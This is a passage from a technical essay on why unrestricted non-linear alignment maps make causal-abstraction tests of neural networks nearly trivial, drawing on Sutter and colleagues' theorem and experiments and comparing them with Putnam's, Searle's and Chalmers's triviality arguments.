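With *N* inputs and one inner variable, the table has *N*² entries. Only *N* of them are natural states, and the map's builder can choose the outputs of the other *N*² − *N*. The three-shape equality task has 81 inputs, so the builder can choose the outputs of 6,480 of the 6,561 entries. A second inner variable in the same layer would raise the total to *N*³.

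The argument also works for an infinite list of inputs, which gives countably many natural states and countably many recombinations. Each coordinate can take uncountably many real values, so every natural state can have a different one. We also need enough unused activation vectors that lead to each required output. Some vector makes the network rank that output strictly first, with probability *m*₁ against *m*₂ for the runner-up. The output stays first unless some output probability changes by at least (*m*₁ − *m*₂)/2. Because the network is continuous, all vectors in some small ball around the original one keep the changes below that margin. The ball contains uncountably many vectors, so uncountably many remain after we use countably many of them. The unused points on the two sides of the map are equally numerous, so a one-to-one pairing between them extends the map to the whole space.

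A high-level model with several steps needs variables in several layers. Sutter and colleagues build the maps one layer at a time, starting from the input, and show that each new map preserves three properties:

- The coordinate assigned to each variable gives the value that the high-level model predicts, whatever interventions took place in earlier layers.
- If the network carries on from its current state, it produces the output that the high-level model predicts.
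- The spare coordinates still identify the values of all earlier variables.

The third property lets the construction continue. Interventions never overwrite the spare coordinates, so the next layer still receives everything needed to work out what should happen there.

### What each assumption contributes

The proof needs countable inputs so that there are enough labels and enough unused states. Text inputs are countable, as are images of a fixed resolution whose pixels take a finite number of values, but inputs that can be any real numbers are not. If the natural states of a network with real-valued inputs fill a whole layer, no unused states are left for the recombinations, and this proof fails. An actual computer can represent only finitely many inputs and activations, so in practice the question is whether there are enough labels and unused states. A single 32-bit number can label about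 four billion states, and the analyst can always give a variable more than one coordinate.

The assumption that no layer loses information limits the result more. If we remove the tag *t* from the XOR network, 01 and 10 produce the same state. Taking V from 01 is then the same operation as taking it from 10, but on the base 00 the high-level model predicts 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. No map can satisfy both predictions. The hand-designed equality network has the same problem. Its sixteen inputs produce only nine different states in the first hidden layer, because first pairs of (0, 0) and (1, 1) both leave h₁ and h₂ at 0. No map can match that layer to an algorithm that copies A1 into an inner variable. An unrestricted test can therefore detect missing information, but a pass shows little more than that the layer still distinguishes the inputs.

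Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, seem to meet this condition. Sutter and colleagues prove that if an untrained transformer's weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, every layer keeps all inputs distinct with probability one. When every weight except one suitably chosen weight is held fixed, two different inputs can produce the same activations only if that weight takes one exact value, which has probability zero under a continuous distribution. There are only countably many pairs of inputs, so the probability that this happens for any pair is also zero. The proof applies this reasoning to the embedding layer (which turns text into vectors), the attention layers and the feed-forward layers. It treats the activations at all positions together and ignores rounding.

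Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, extend this to trained models by showing that gradient descent almost surely creates no collisions in any finite number of steps, provided that the network's components are smooth in a certain sense and the step sizes lie between 0 and 1. Their result also covers the last position alone, which matters because analysts often intervene at a single position. They compared the last-position activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions in any layer of any model they tested. Someone could still engineer a collision, for instance by giving two vocabulary items identical embeddings.

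These results are only about exact equality, and states that differ can still be very close together. Sutter and colleagues checked 1.28 million inputs to a small network trained on the equality task and found no collisions. But the smallest distance they measured between two inputs shrank from about 0.085 at the input to about 0.0003 in the third layer. A map learned from data may not be able to tell such close states apart, although a lookup table can.

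The assumption that outputs are reachable makes it possible to fill in the recombinations. For many tasks, it adds almost nothing to the assumption that the network solves the task. If some input has the answer *y* and the network gets it right, then the activations on that input lead to *y* from every layer, and the assumption could fail only if there is an exact tie. The assumption matters more when the high-level model predicts, under intervention, an answer that no ordinary input has.

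Language models can in principle have such unreachable answers, because the final layer has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens (words or pieces of words). Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, looked for tokens that can never come first and found some, all very infrequent, in 13 of 150 public models. In most modern transformers, each block normalises its input, processes it, and adds the result to the original input. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that a block of this form can produce any vector, so an answer that is reachable from the last layer is also reachable from earlier ones. They also show that attention and two-layer ReLU networks do not in general have this property without the normalisation and addition.

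The match depends on the spare neuron. Suppose the XOR network had a single hidden unit that took a different value on each input, and we assigned it to V. An interchange intervention would then replace the entire state of the layer, so the network would always output the source's answer. With 10 as the source and 01 as the base, it would output 1 where the high-level model predicts 0. The match would also fail if V2 depended on V1 and both had coordinates in the same layer, because copying V1 from a source would leave V2's coordinate at its old value when it should change. The theorem therefore doesn't cover algorithms that need more sequential steps than the network has layers. Large models have enough layers for the short algorithms that people usually propose.

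Finally, the network has to solve the task because the map cannot change ordinary runs. Applying a map and then its inverse returns the original activations, so if the network gets an input wrong, the corresponding bold entry in the table is wrong under every map. This rules out an exact match, but the score can still be high. A network that got all four XOR inputs wrong could still pass all twelve recombinations, for an IIA of 0.75, as long as both outputs remained reachable. With a thousand inputs, the same construction would give an IIA of 0.999 to a network that never answered correctly. Even an untrained network can therefore get a high IIA with a very flexible map, as Sutter and colleagues found in their experiments.

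### A proof of existence only

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from data or that it would work on inputs its builder had not considered. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting, because it requires perfect information about the network's structure and the activations on which the analyst intervenes.

Adding one input to a domain of *N* adds 2*N* + 1 entries to the table, one for a new natural state and 2*N* for new recombinations. A fifth input to the XOR network would add eight recombinations, and the sixteen existing entries don't show how to fill them. The map built above would leave these points where they are, so the outcome of each swap would depend on what the network does there.

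Sutter and colleagues saw this gap between existence and learning with one of the algorithms they tried. They could not train a flexible map that worked, even though the layer appeared to contain the necessary information. The theorem therefore does not imply that every high score from a non-linear map is an artefact. But if the analyst allows every invertible map, a false hypothesis could also have produced a high score, which removes one common argument for taking such a score seriously.

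Requiring the map to be smooth would not change this on a finite domain. In two or more dimensions, a smooth invertible function can move any finite list of distinct points to any other such list of the same length. A smooth map could therefore match all sixteen pairs in the XOR table.

### Why linear maps do not allow the same construction

The construction depends on choosing freely where each recombination goes. A linear map does not leave that choice open. If φ is linear, the formula for an interchange intervention simplifies to

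$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + Q\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}), \qquad Q = \phi^{-1} P_X\, \phi$$

The matrix Q is the same for every base and source. In a layer with *d* units, it has *d*² entries regardless of the number of inputs, while the table has *N*² − *N* recombinations to place. Choosing Q fixes the location of every recombination.

Swapping base and source therefore reverses the change exactly, so no linear map can match V to the hidden layer of the XOR network. Take the inputs 01 and 10, on both of which *u* is 1. If 01 is the base and 10 the source, the high-level model predicts 1 XOR 1 = 0, so the intervention must lower *u* to 0.5 or less. If 10 is the base and 01 the source, the model predicts 0 XOR 0 = 0, so *u* must fall again. But if the first intervention lowers *u* by some amount, the second raises it by the same amount. At least one of the two predictions therefore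 fails, whichever linear map we choose and whatever tags *t* holds. A linear test correctly rejects V on this network, while an unrestricted test accepts V along with thousands of incompatible alternatives.

Linear maps still have considerable freedom when a layer has more units than the domain has inputs, and they can link two unrelated parts of a network. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about grammar. It starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are", and adds one neuron that records whether the subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1). The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one, and gender has no effect on its verbs.

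A rotation of the layer can place one new coordinate halfway between the gender neuron and the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Replacing that coordinate with its value from a source changes both components by half the sum of their differences between source and base. If the base has "man", the source has "woman" and both subjects are singular, the gender component differs by 2 and the number component doesn't differ. The swap still changes the number component by 1. If that change is large enough, the verb changes from "is" to "are", and the subject's gender appears to control the number of the verb.

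The result resembles the circuit M\*, where the recoding linked a variable that held information but had no effect to another that controlled the output. This can also happen without a specially added neuron. *Parasite Features* reports that DAS found such combinations in language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

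## What flexible maps achieved on trained and untrained networks

The theorem does not show whether gradient descent can find a suitable map from a realistic amount of data. Sutter and colleagues tested this by running distributed alignment search with increasingly flexible maps, first on small networks and then on language models. They scored each map on held-out interventions, so a lookup table of the training cases would not have been enough.

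### Three kinds of map

The simplest map is the identity, which leaves the neurons as they are. This map has nothing to learn, so the search is over groups of neurons. The search builds each high-level variable's group one neuron at a time, each time adding the neuron that reduces the loss most.

The second kind is an orthogonal map, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. It has 120 free parameters in a layer of 16 units. Sutter and colleagues call these maps linear, although not all invertible linear maps are orthogonal.

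The third kind is a reversible residual network, a design that Aidan Gomez and colleagues introduced in 2017. It is a neural network in its own right, which the analyst trains as the alignment map. Each of its layers splits the incoming numbers into two halves, *a* and *b*, and computes

$$a' = a + F(b) \qquad b' = b + G(a')$$

where F and G are small neural networks. To undo the step, one computes

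$$b = b' - G(a') \qquad a = a' - F(b)$$

This works whatever F and G are, even if neither can be inverted. For example, let F square its input and G triple it. The pair (3, 2) becomes *a′* = 3 + 4 = 7 and *b′* = 2 + 21 = 23. Reversing the steps gives *b* = 23 − 21 = 2 and then *a* = 7 − 4 = 3.

The analyst can make a reversible map more complex by stacking more layers or widening the networks inside each layer. With such a map, unlike a linear one, the effect of copying a coordinate can depend on the base in complicated ways.

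### The equality task

In this version of the hierarchical equality task, each of the four objects is a vector of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. A network with three hidden layers of 16 units learned the task from about a million examples and answered more than 99 per cent of new cases correctly. Sutter and colleagues then fitted maps for the three-comparison algorithm and its two rivals. The first, "left equality relation", stores only whether the first pair matches, and the second, "identity of first argument", stores a copy of the first object. The researchers used 1.28 million interventions to fit the maps for each algorithm and another 10,000 to test them.

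The identity map generally did worst. With orthogonal maps, the first two algorithms scored much lower in layer 3 than in the earlier layers, as in the original experiments with DAS. A reversible map with ten layers gave nearly perfect scores in all three layers of the network. This removed the contrast from which an analyst would naturally conclude that the network first works out the equalities and has largely merged them into an answer by layer 3.

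Sutter and colleagues also tried the three-comparison algorithm on the first layer of networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing about equality, yet the most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80 per cent in the best of five runs. Sampling error cannot explain this, since the standard error with 10,000 tests is at most half a percentage point. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually reached higher scores too. One-layer reversible maps scored higher on the trained network when they were wider or when each variable had more coordinates.

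The "identity of first argument" algorithm stayed near 50 per cent with all three kinds of map. The network kept the sampled inputs distinct, but the differences this algorithm needs are very small. In layer 3, the closest inputs that agreed on both equalities were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest inputs that disagreed on at least one were about 0.015 apart. A map can therefore recover the equalities much more easily than the identity of a particular object. When fitted to the full training set, the reversible map did not exceed 55 per cent even on those cases, although it could fit a set of only 1,000 cases. Sutter and colleagues concluded that it probably lacked the capacity for such a complicated function.

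Reversible maps failed to learn the required interventions for the first-argument algorithm, but for the other two algorithms they learned interventions that worked almost perfectly on new cases. They did the same for most of the language models described below. The one failure led Geiger and colleagues to write, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, that the interventions "could not even be learned using multi-layered reversible neural networks". This is misleading because a reader would conclude that the triviality problem exists only in principle. However, nobody has learned the particular map built in the proof, which deals with each recombination separately.

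The theorem does not strictly cover the equality experiments, because their inputs are vectors of real numbers, which are not countable. The untrained networks also fall outside the theorem because they do not solve the task. The failure of the first-argument algorithm therefore does not contradict the theorem, and the successes are evidence that flexible maps can fit networks it does not cover.

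### Networks trained to run a known algorithm

A network might compute the intermediate results of two algorithms, so high scores for both do not by themselves show that either is wrong. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which they knew which algorithm each network had been trained to use.

The task has three pairs of objects. Let E₁, E₂ and E₃ be true when the objects in the first, second and third pairs match, respectively. The correct answer is "(E₁ and E₂) or (E₂ and E₃)", which is equivalent to "E₂ and (E₁ or E₃)". The And-Or-And algorithm stores "E₁ and E₂" and "E₂ and E₃", then joins them with "or". The And-Or algorithm stores E₂ and "E₁ or E₃", then joins them with "and".

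Sutter and colleagues trained one network to give the outputs that And-Or-And predicts, both on ordinary runs and when they swapped fixed groups of neurons in its second layer. They trained a second network the same way on And-Or. Both networks answered more than 99.9 per cent of ordinary cases correctly. The table gives approximate scores for maps fitted to the second layer.

| Algorithm used in training | Algorithm tested | IIA, identity or orthogonal map | IIA, reversible map |
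|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | 0.75 | nearly 1.00 |
| And-Or | And-Or | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The simpler maps picked out the right algorithm in both networks, and the reversible map made the two almost indistinguishable.

In the And-Or-And network, the reversible map must have used more than the two conjunctions that the network was trained to store. Both conjunctions are false when E₂ is true but E₁ and E₃ are false, and also whenever E₂ is false. If we set "E₁ or E₃" to true, And-Or predicts "true" in the first case and "false" in the second, although the stored conjunctions are the same in both. To get such cases right, the map must have used other differences between the activations, which the network preserves but does not need for And-Or-And.

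This is the strongest of the small-network results, because the experimenters had trained each network to implement a specific algorithm, and a rival algorithm still scored almost perfectly under a flexible map. But on a network trained on this task in the ordinary way, one-layer reversible maps never reached a perfect score for And-Or in the second layer, no matter how wide they were.

### Indirect object identification

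The language-model experiments used indirect object identification, a common test task in interpretability research. A prompt introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and then begins a sentence in which Kristi gives something to someone, so the correct continuation is "Juana". The model's answer is whichever of the two names has the higher-ranked first token, so guessing would be right about half the time.

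The high-level model has a single intermediate variable that records the order of the names. If A and B are introduced in that order and A then gives something away, the pattern is ABAB and the answer is B. If B is the giver, the pattern is ABBA and the answer is A. Copying the variable from an ABAB prompt into an ABBA prompt should therefore change the ABBA prompt's answer from its first name to its second.

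Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on four models from Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints from different stages of training. The models had 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The researchers applied the maps to the middle layer and assigned half of its coordinates to the pattern variable. Only the two largest models learned the task.

With reversible maps, the algorithm fitted untrained models of all four sizes perfectly. It fitted the fully trained 31M and 70M models, which cannot do the task, less well than their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models end up with activations that point in very similar directions, which makes it harder for the map to tell prompts apart. A higher IIA did not go with a greater ability to do the task.

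The 410M model began to do the task at around training step 3,000, but the most flexible maps fitted the model long before that.

| Map | Fit to the 410M model during training |
|---|---|
| Reversible, 8 layers | Nearly perfect at every step, including with random weights |
| Reversible, 4 layers | Similar, except for a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible, 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect as training advances |
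| Orthogonal | Nearly perfect only in the fully trained model; roughly follows the model's own accuracy |

The dip may come from a stage when the model mostly predicts common words and makes little use of context, so its activations contain less information about the prompt. Overall, the complexity needed for a perfect score fell as the model learned, which suggests that training made the pattern more accessible. The eight-layer map's score did not reveal that change because it was nearly 100 per cent both before and after training.

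A poor score is also hard to interpret, because the search can miss a map that exists. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map to the untrained 31M model, the loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then dropped suddenly. The full run took about 7,800 steps (two passes over a million interventions in batches of 256). Someone who had stopped at step 5,000 would have reported that no map could be found. For the two smaller models, the search converged only with higher numerical precision and a different learning rate.

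Results also varied across five versions of the 410M model, each trained from a different random seed. One never learned the task. Another learned it, but even complex maps could not align the algorithm with it. The others gave perfect scores with reversible maps. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the alignment failed because they had not trained the map well enough, and they had not tuned its settings extensively. Their explanation is a guess, though a plausible one given how late the loss fell in the other run.

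### How a failing network can score near 100 per cent

In the XOR example, a network that got every ordinary run wrong could still pass all the recombinations. Sutter and colleagues do not work out how far this goes, but we can derive a general ceiling from the same reasoning. The network's own mistakes are certain to count against the score only in the *N* pairs out of *N*² whose source and base are the same input. If the network answers a share *p* of the inputs correctly and every pair is equally likely, the highest possible score is

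$$\mathrm{IIA}_{\max} = \frac{N^2 - N + pN}{N^2} = 1 - \frac{1-p}{N}$$

provided that the network can produce every required answer from that layer and that the map can be as complicated as necessary. A network that guesses on a thousand inputs has *p* = 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.9995.

Ordinary runs counted even less in the equality experiments, because every case used to fit or test a map involved an intervention. Two-thirds of the cases changed one of the two equalities in the three-comparison algorithm, and one-third changed both. The inputs came from a continuous range, so the source and the base were practically never identical. The network's accuracy on ordinary runs therefore did not directly affect the score, and Sutter and colleagues reported it separately. In the language task, pairing a thousand prompts at random would match a prompt with itself about once in a thousand tests.

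A map that isolated only the pattern variable could not achieve a near-perfect score on a network that fails the task. Suppose the coordinates assigned to the variable took one value on every ABAB prompt and another on every ABBA prompt. Copying them between two prompts with the same pattern would then leave the network's answer unchanged. If half of all pairs share a pattern and the network is right half the time, at least a quarter of the tests must fail, so the score cannot exceed 75 per cent. The untrained models scored 100 per cent. On these assumptions, the coordinates must have differed between prompts with the same pattern, and the map must have used those differences to correct the network's answers.

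In an untrained model, different prompts already produce different activations, and for each name, some activations lead the model to output it. The map learns to connect the two sets of activations, which would normally count as doing the task. The learned connection was fairly specific to the training data, since it failed on the untrained model when the test prompts used new names.

The evidence from the untrained equality networks is weaker on this point. By the same calculation, a map that isolates the two equalities could score at most about 79 per cent, because the tests that change both variables leave fewer cases in which nothing changes. A score of just over 80 per cent would be only slightly higher.

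### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues conclude from the theorem and the experiments that analysts who stop requiring alignment maps to be linear are "left with no principled way to balance the inherent trade-off" between a map's complexity and its accuracy. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma. An analyst who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes in some other way, but one who allows any map can find almost any algorithm. Between these extremes, accuracy tends to rise with complexity, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't specify how much complexity to allow.

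The dilemma implies that IIA alone cannot show which maps to use, not that networks encode information non-linearly or that every result from a non-linear map is false. For example, on the 410M model, the orthogonal map's score roughly followed the model's ability, while the eight-layer map's score was always high. Sutter and colleagues are tempted to trust the orthogonal map and infer that the model encodes the pattern linearly, but say that they cannot justify this formally. They also point out that the orthogonal map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task.

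The comparison gives some support to the linear map, because a test that separates a model that can do the task from one that cannot is more informative than a test that both pass. But this argument requires already knowing whether each model can do the task, and it does not show that the map identifies the right intermediate variable.

Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case which maps to allow. Analysts with independent reason to think that a network encodes the relevant features linearly may use only linear maps. Others will have to examine how accuracy changes with the map's complexity. Researchers had already faced this problem with probes (classifiers trained to read information from activations) and had not solved it. In a later paper, *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues argue that a correct account of a network's features must predict the results of interventions,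 but that even a rotation, which is a linear map, can pass this test without giving a correct account.

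## Comparing the result with Putnam's and Searle's arguments

Philosophers met a similar problem decades earlier, when they asked what it takes for a physical object, such as a brain, to carry out a particular computation. The simplest answer is that someone can group the object's physical states into types and pair these types with the states of the computation. The object must move between the matching types whenever the computation's rules lead from one state to another. Curtis-Trudel's *Computation in Context* calls this the simple mapping account. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that, on an account of this kind, every ordinary object carries out every computation of a certain simple sort.

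Sutter and colleagues do not discuss this literature, but their theorem is directly relevant to it. Philosophers answered Putnam by adding conditions to the simple account, and causal abstraction includes most of those conditions.

### Putnam's construction

Putnam's argument concerns finite-state automata, abstract machines with a finite number of states and a rule for moving between them. He begins with automata that take no inputs, such as one that alternates between two states, A and B. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) quotes Putnam's construction at length. The version below applies it to a rock and shortens the period from seven minutes to four, from 12:00 to 12:04.

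1. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. His reason is that radiation from natural clocks reaches every ordinary object and keeps changing it.
2. Let s1 be the set of all total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on. These sets do not overlap, because no state recurs.
3. Define "A" as "s1 or s3" and "B" as "s2 or s4".
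4. Over the four minutes the rock is in A, B, A and B, as the automaton requires.
5. Putnam then argues that being in A causes the rock to move into B. Given its total state at one moment and the outside influences on it from then on, the laws of nature determine what it does next.

The same four minutes also fit a machine that cycles through three states, P, Q and R.

| Minute starting | State of the rock | Two-state machine | Three-state machine |
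|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | P |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | Q |
| 12:02 | s3 | A | R |
| 12:03 | s4 | B | P |

The last two columns differ only in the grouping. Curtis-Trudel points out that arguments of this type use almost nothing about the object except its number of states. He adds that their conclusion would be a problem for science. If a robot implements every path-finding algorithm, knowing that it implements a particular one does not help us predict its route, but whatever route it takes, we can afterwards find an algorithm that fits.

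### Searle's wall and Hinckfuss's bucket

Searle made a similar claim in much less detail in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He said that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run any program, including any that the brain runs. According to the philosopher Oron Shagrir, Ian Hinckfuss had suggested in the 1970s that a bucket of water in the sun can implement the functional organization of a human being if we group its states suitably.

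Searle's deeper objection was that something counts as a computer only because an observer assigns 0s and 1s to its states, whereas a carburettor has to produce certain physical effects. He accepted that a tighter definition of computation could probably avoid the conclusion that every wall runs every program, but he thought an observer would still have to assign the 0s and 1s. Chalmers replies that people can choose between several descriptions of a system, but whether each description is true is an objective matter.

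The 2025 theorem supports a version of the claim about the wall, but not the claim about observers, because whether the network passes is a matter of fact once an analyst has fixed a map.

### One run and a free choice of states

Putnam's basic construction depends on using a single run and an unrestricted map. If someone had warmed the rock slightly at 12:02, it would have passed through different total states in the last two minutes, and the definitions of A and B do not cover those states. We could add them to the definitions, but only after finding out what they were.

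Suppose we keep the single run but fix the meaning of the states in advance, so that A means "below 20 degrees" and B means "20 degrees or above". A rock that warms steadily in the sun then goes from A to B once, instead of alternating between them.

An analyst who tests a neural network on one input can choose a separate value map for each high-level variable, whereas Putnam has to use the same definition of A in the first minute and the third. His definition works because the states never recur, so he can give each one any label.

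### The mapping must hold counterfactually

Chalmers's main objection is that Putnam's construction does not establish what the rock would have done in other circumstances. An automaton's rule specifies what would happen in any of its states, however the system got there. The rock fails to meet this requirement in two ways. First, its transitions depend on its surroundings, so a small disturbance could have sent it into a different state. Putnam's causal argument assumes that we already know the outside influences during the following minute, but the rock's present state does not include that information. Second, many automata have states that a given run never reaches. Putnam's mapping assigns no physical states to these, so it matches only the sequence of states on that run.

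But Chalmers shows that a slightly better object, one with a clock and a dial, passes the counterfactual test. The clock is a part that reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and the dial is a part that stays wherever someone sets it. Suppose an automaton moves from A to B, from B to A, and from C to A. If it starts in A, it never reaches C. We can label the object's states as follows.

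| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | A | B | A |

If the dial is at 1, the object alternates between A and B. If it had been at 2, the object would have started in C and moved to A, as the rule requires. We can add a dial position for every state not yet covered. If the clock also runs forever, so that every column has a successor, the object implements every finite-state automaton that takes no inputs.

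Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. Each starting state leads to a single sequence of states that ends in a cycle, so even a demanding test of the mapping has little structure to check.

### Inputs and a system that records them

Putnam made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs. Convention restricts how we can interpret a system's inputs and outputs, so a rock does not implement every automaton of this kind. But he argued that a system with a given input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. Any two systems that behaved alike would then have the same functional organization. This would undermine functionalism, the view that having a mind consists in having the right functional organization.

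The original construction does not establish this either, since it covers only the inputs that the system happens to receive. Chalmers again repairs it, this time by adding an input record, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. We can then work out which state the automaton would be in after each sequence and label the matching state of the record with it. If no sequence leads to a particular state of the automaton, we can use a dial to cover that state, as before.

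For instance, suppose a device always outputs 0 and keeps a list of the bits it has received. Another automaton also always outputs 0, but its state tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. We count the 1s in each of the device's possible lists and label the list "odd" or "even". After receiving 1, 0, 1, the device is in a state labeled "even", and another 1 moves it to a state labeled "odd". The labels match the automaton's states for every sequence, so the device implements the automaton, although only the person who wrote the labels has worked out whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

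Chalmers uses a more dramatic example, an automaton that performs a long calculation to determine whether a number is prime and then outputs 0 regardless. A device that only outputs 0 also implements this automaton if it has an input record and a dial. He calls this result counterintuitive but accepts that it is unavoidable for this type of automaton. One possible remedy is to require that the record be causally relevant to what the system does, but he doubts that this would work for automata that always output 0.

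### States made of separate parts

Chalmers's preferred remedy is a richer kind of automaton, the combinatorial-state automaton. Its state is a list of values, one for each part, and the next value of each part can depend on the current values of all the others. Chalmers requires each part to correspond to its own physical region. The rules must also hold for every combination of values, including those that never occur in practice. Constructive abstraction imposes much the same conditions when it matches each high-level variable to its own group of neurons.

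The trick works only if every part's record includes the previous contents of *all* the parts. If part 1 recorded only its own history, its next state could not depend on part 2, and the automaton's rules usually require that it does. With three parts, the records then triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. Chalmers concludes that no realistic system could meet the definition in this way. He still thinks that a system this large should not count as an implementation, and suggests that a better definition might require a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition.

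He also explains why the parts have to occupy separate regions. If the value of each part could be an arbitrary function of the whole system, the list of parts would add no constraint, and the richer automaton would be as easy to implement as an ordinary one. But he admits that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since in a computer with virtual memory the same item can be in different places at different times. He leaves open whether a weaker kind of independence would be enough.

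### Natural states

Another response is to reject states such as "s1 or s3" because they are unnatural. Curtis-Trudel associates this response with Peter Godfrey-Smith, who also put forward a new triviality argument in 2009. Godfrey-Smith distinguished a system's inner workings from the outer layer of devices that receives its inputs and produces its outputs. In his argument, a sufficiently complex object may already have inner states that we could group into the organization of an intelligent agent, and lack only the right outer layer. He thought functionalists could resist this conclusion, but only by weakening their claim that functional descriptions are independent of physical detail.

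Chalmers doubts that any objective line between natural and unnatural states can rule out trivial implementations. He needs an objective line because he thinks it is an objective matter whether something has a mind. Someone studying a neural network does not need one, because a restriction on maps can be useful if it helps to predict what the network will do, even if it does not reflect a deep division in nature.

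### Where the theorem goes further

The table compares Putnam's rock and the input record with a network that meets the theorem's conditions.

| | Putnam's rock | Device with an input record | Network in the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receives a label | The whole state, in each interval | The whole state, after each input sequence | Separate coordinates of each layer |
| What must be distinct | States at different times | States after different input sequences | States on different inputs |
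| What the match covers | One run | Every input sequence and starting state | Every input and every interchange intervention |
| Required outputs | None | Correct for every input sequence | Correct for every input |

The rock only has to keep changing, whereas the network has to solve the task. In this respect the theorem resembles Putnam's claim about automata with inputs and outputs. For networks and algorithms that meet the other four conditions, some map makes the algorithm a distributed abstraction of the network exactly when the two give the same outputs. The theorem shows that such a map exists if the outputs match. The converse holds because no map can change the network's ordinary runs. So with unrestricted maps, "this network implements the algorithm" means only that the network behaves as if it did, which is what Putnam said of functional organization.

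The match in the theorem covers many more counterfactuals than the one for the rock. It also holds for recombined states that no input produces, as Chalmers demands of separate parts. Godfrey-Smith thought this demand could be too strict, because in a system that ages, it might require a part in a youthful state to work properly alongside parts in an old one. Interchange interventions create similar combinations when they put a value from one run into another, and the map in the theorem passes every such test.

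The match doesn't cover every possible disturbance. In the XOR example, the map pairs the activations *u* = 0 and *t* = 14 with the coordinates (3, 2), from which we read V = 1. If noise changes *t* to 14.01, the map leaves the state unchanged, so its first coordinate is 0, which has no label. The network still outputs 0, but V no longer has a value. This resembles the objection that a small disturbance would have put the rock in a different state, but here the builder can fix the problem. Because the number of inputs is finite, the map can move a small disc around each point, and the value map can accept approximate coordinates. Requiring some tolerance to noise would therefore exclude only carelessly built maps.

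### Is a layer that preserves its input an input record?

A layer that keeps all inputs distinct has the same role as the record. In both cases, the system keeps enough information for someone else to calculate the intermediate value, and the mapping contains the result of that calculation. The tag *t* in the XOR network is almost literally an input record because, like the list of bits in the device that always outputs 0, it differs for every input and has no effect on the output.

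But an ordinary record would fail once the analyst started to recombine parts. The theorem's map avoids this failure as the giant automaton does, by making each new coordinate identify the layer's entire state. The network holds this information only once, and the map copies it into every coordinate.

The rapid growth that Chalmers describes also has a counterpart here. Suppose there are *N* inputs and each step of the algorithm has one variable, in its own layer, with one spare coordinate. The first of these layers receives *N* different states, and recombining their coordinates gives *N*² states. If the next layer keeps all of these distinct, recombination there gives *N*⁴. After *k* steps the number is

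$$N^{2^k}$$

if we include interventions whose sources were themselves runs with interventions. This causes no difficulty in the theorem, because a single real number can serve as any of infinitely many labels. On a real computer, a thousand inputs and ten steps would give 10³⁰⁷² states. Telling them apart takes about 10,200 bits, or some 320 numbers of 32 bits each, and layers in large language models have thousands of units. Twenty steps would take more than 300,000 such numbers.

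For short algorithms, we cannot dismiss the false implementation by saying that the system would have to be impossibly large, because the network can be an ordinary size. A map that listed all 10³⁰⁷² states separately could never exist, but the reversible maps that Sutter and colleagues trained scored almost perfectly on the equality and name tasks without such a list.

### Which replies still work

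Requiring the mapping to hold counterfactually rules out the rock as an implementation, but it doesn't block the theorem, which already covers a large set of counterfactuals. Requiring inputs and outputs to match doesn't help either, because the theorem already assumes that the network produces the correct output for each input.

Requiring separate physical parts still works if we fix the parts in advance. In the XOR network, no group of neurons can stand for V, because swapping *t* alone never changes the output, and swapping *u*, with or without *t*, always gives the source's output. But the same requirement rejects the small "and" network, which is the kind of case for which causal abstraction allows alignment maps.

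Chalmers left open the question of a weaker kind of independence, and alignment maps are a possible answer. The new coordinates need not belong to separate regions, but the analyst can still change any one of them while holding the others fixed. The theorem shows that this kind of independence is too weak if any invertible map is allowed. Chalmers also suggested a definition in two stages. The system first implements a complex automaton part by part, and a purely mathematical relation then connects that automaton to a simpler one. Distributed abstraction has a similar structure. He warned that the two-stage definition would depend heavily on the mathematical relation, and the theorem confirms that it is not enough to require that some invertible function exists.

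The XOR network would pass a test of causal relevance that checks only for an effect, because interventions on V do change the output. Those interventions work by changing *u*, but on ordinary runs *t* distinguishes inputs with the same answer. A useful condition would require the differences that carry the variable to be the ones that also affect the output. Requiring a uniform mechanism would exclude a map that handles every recombination separately, but "uniform" needs a precise definition before anyone can apply the requirement to a trained map.

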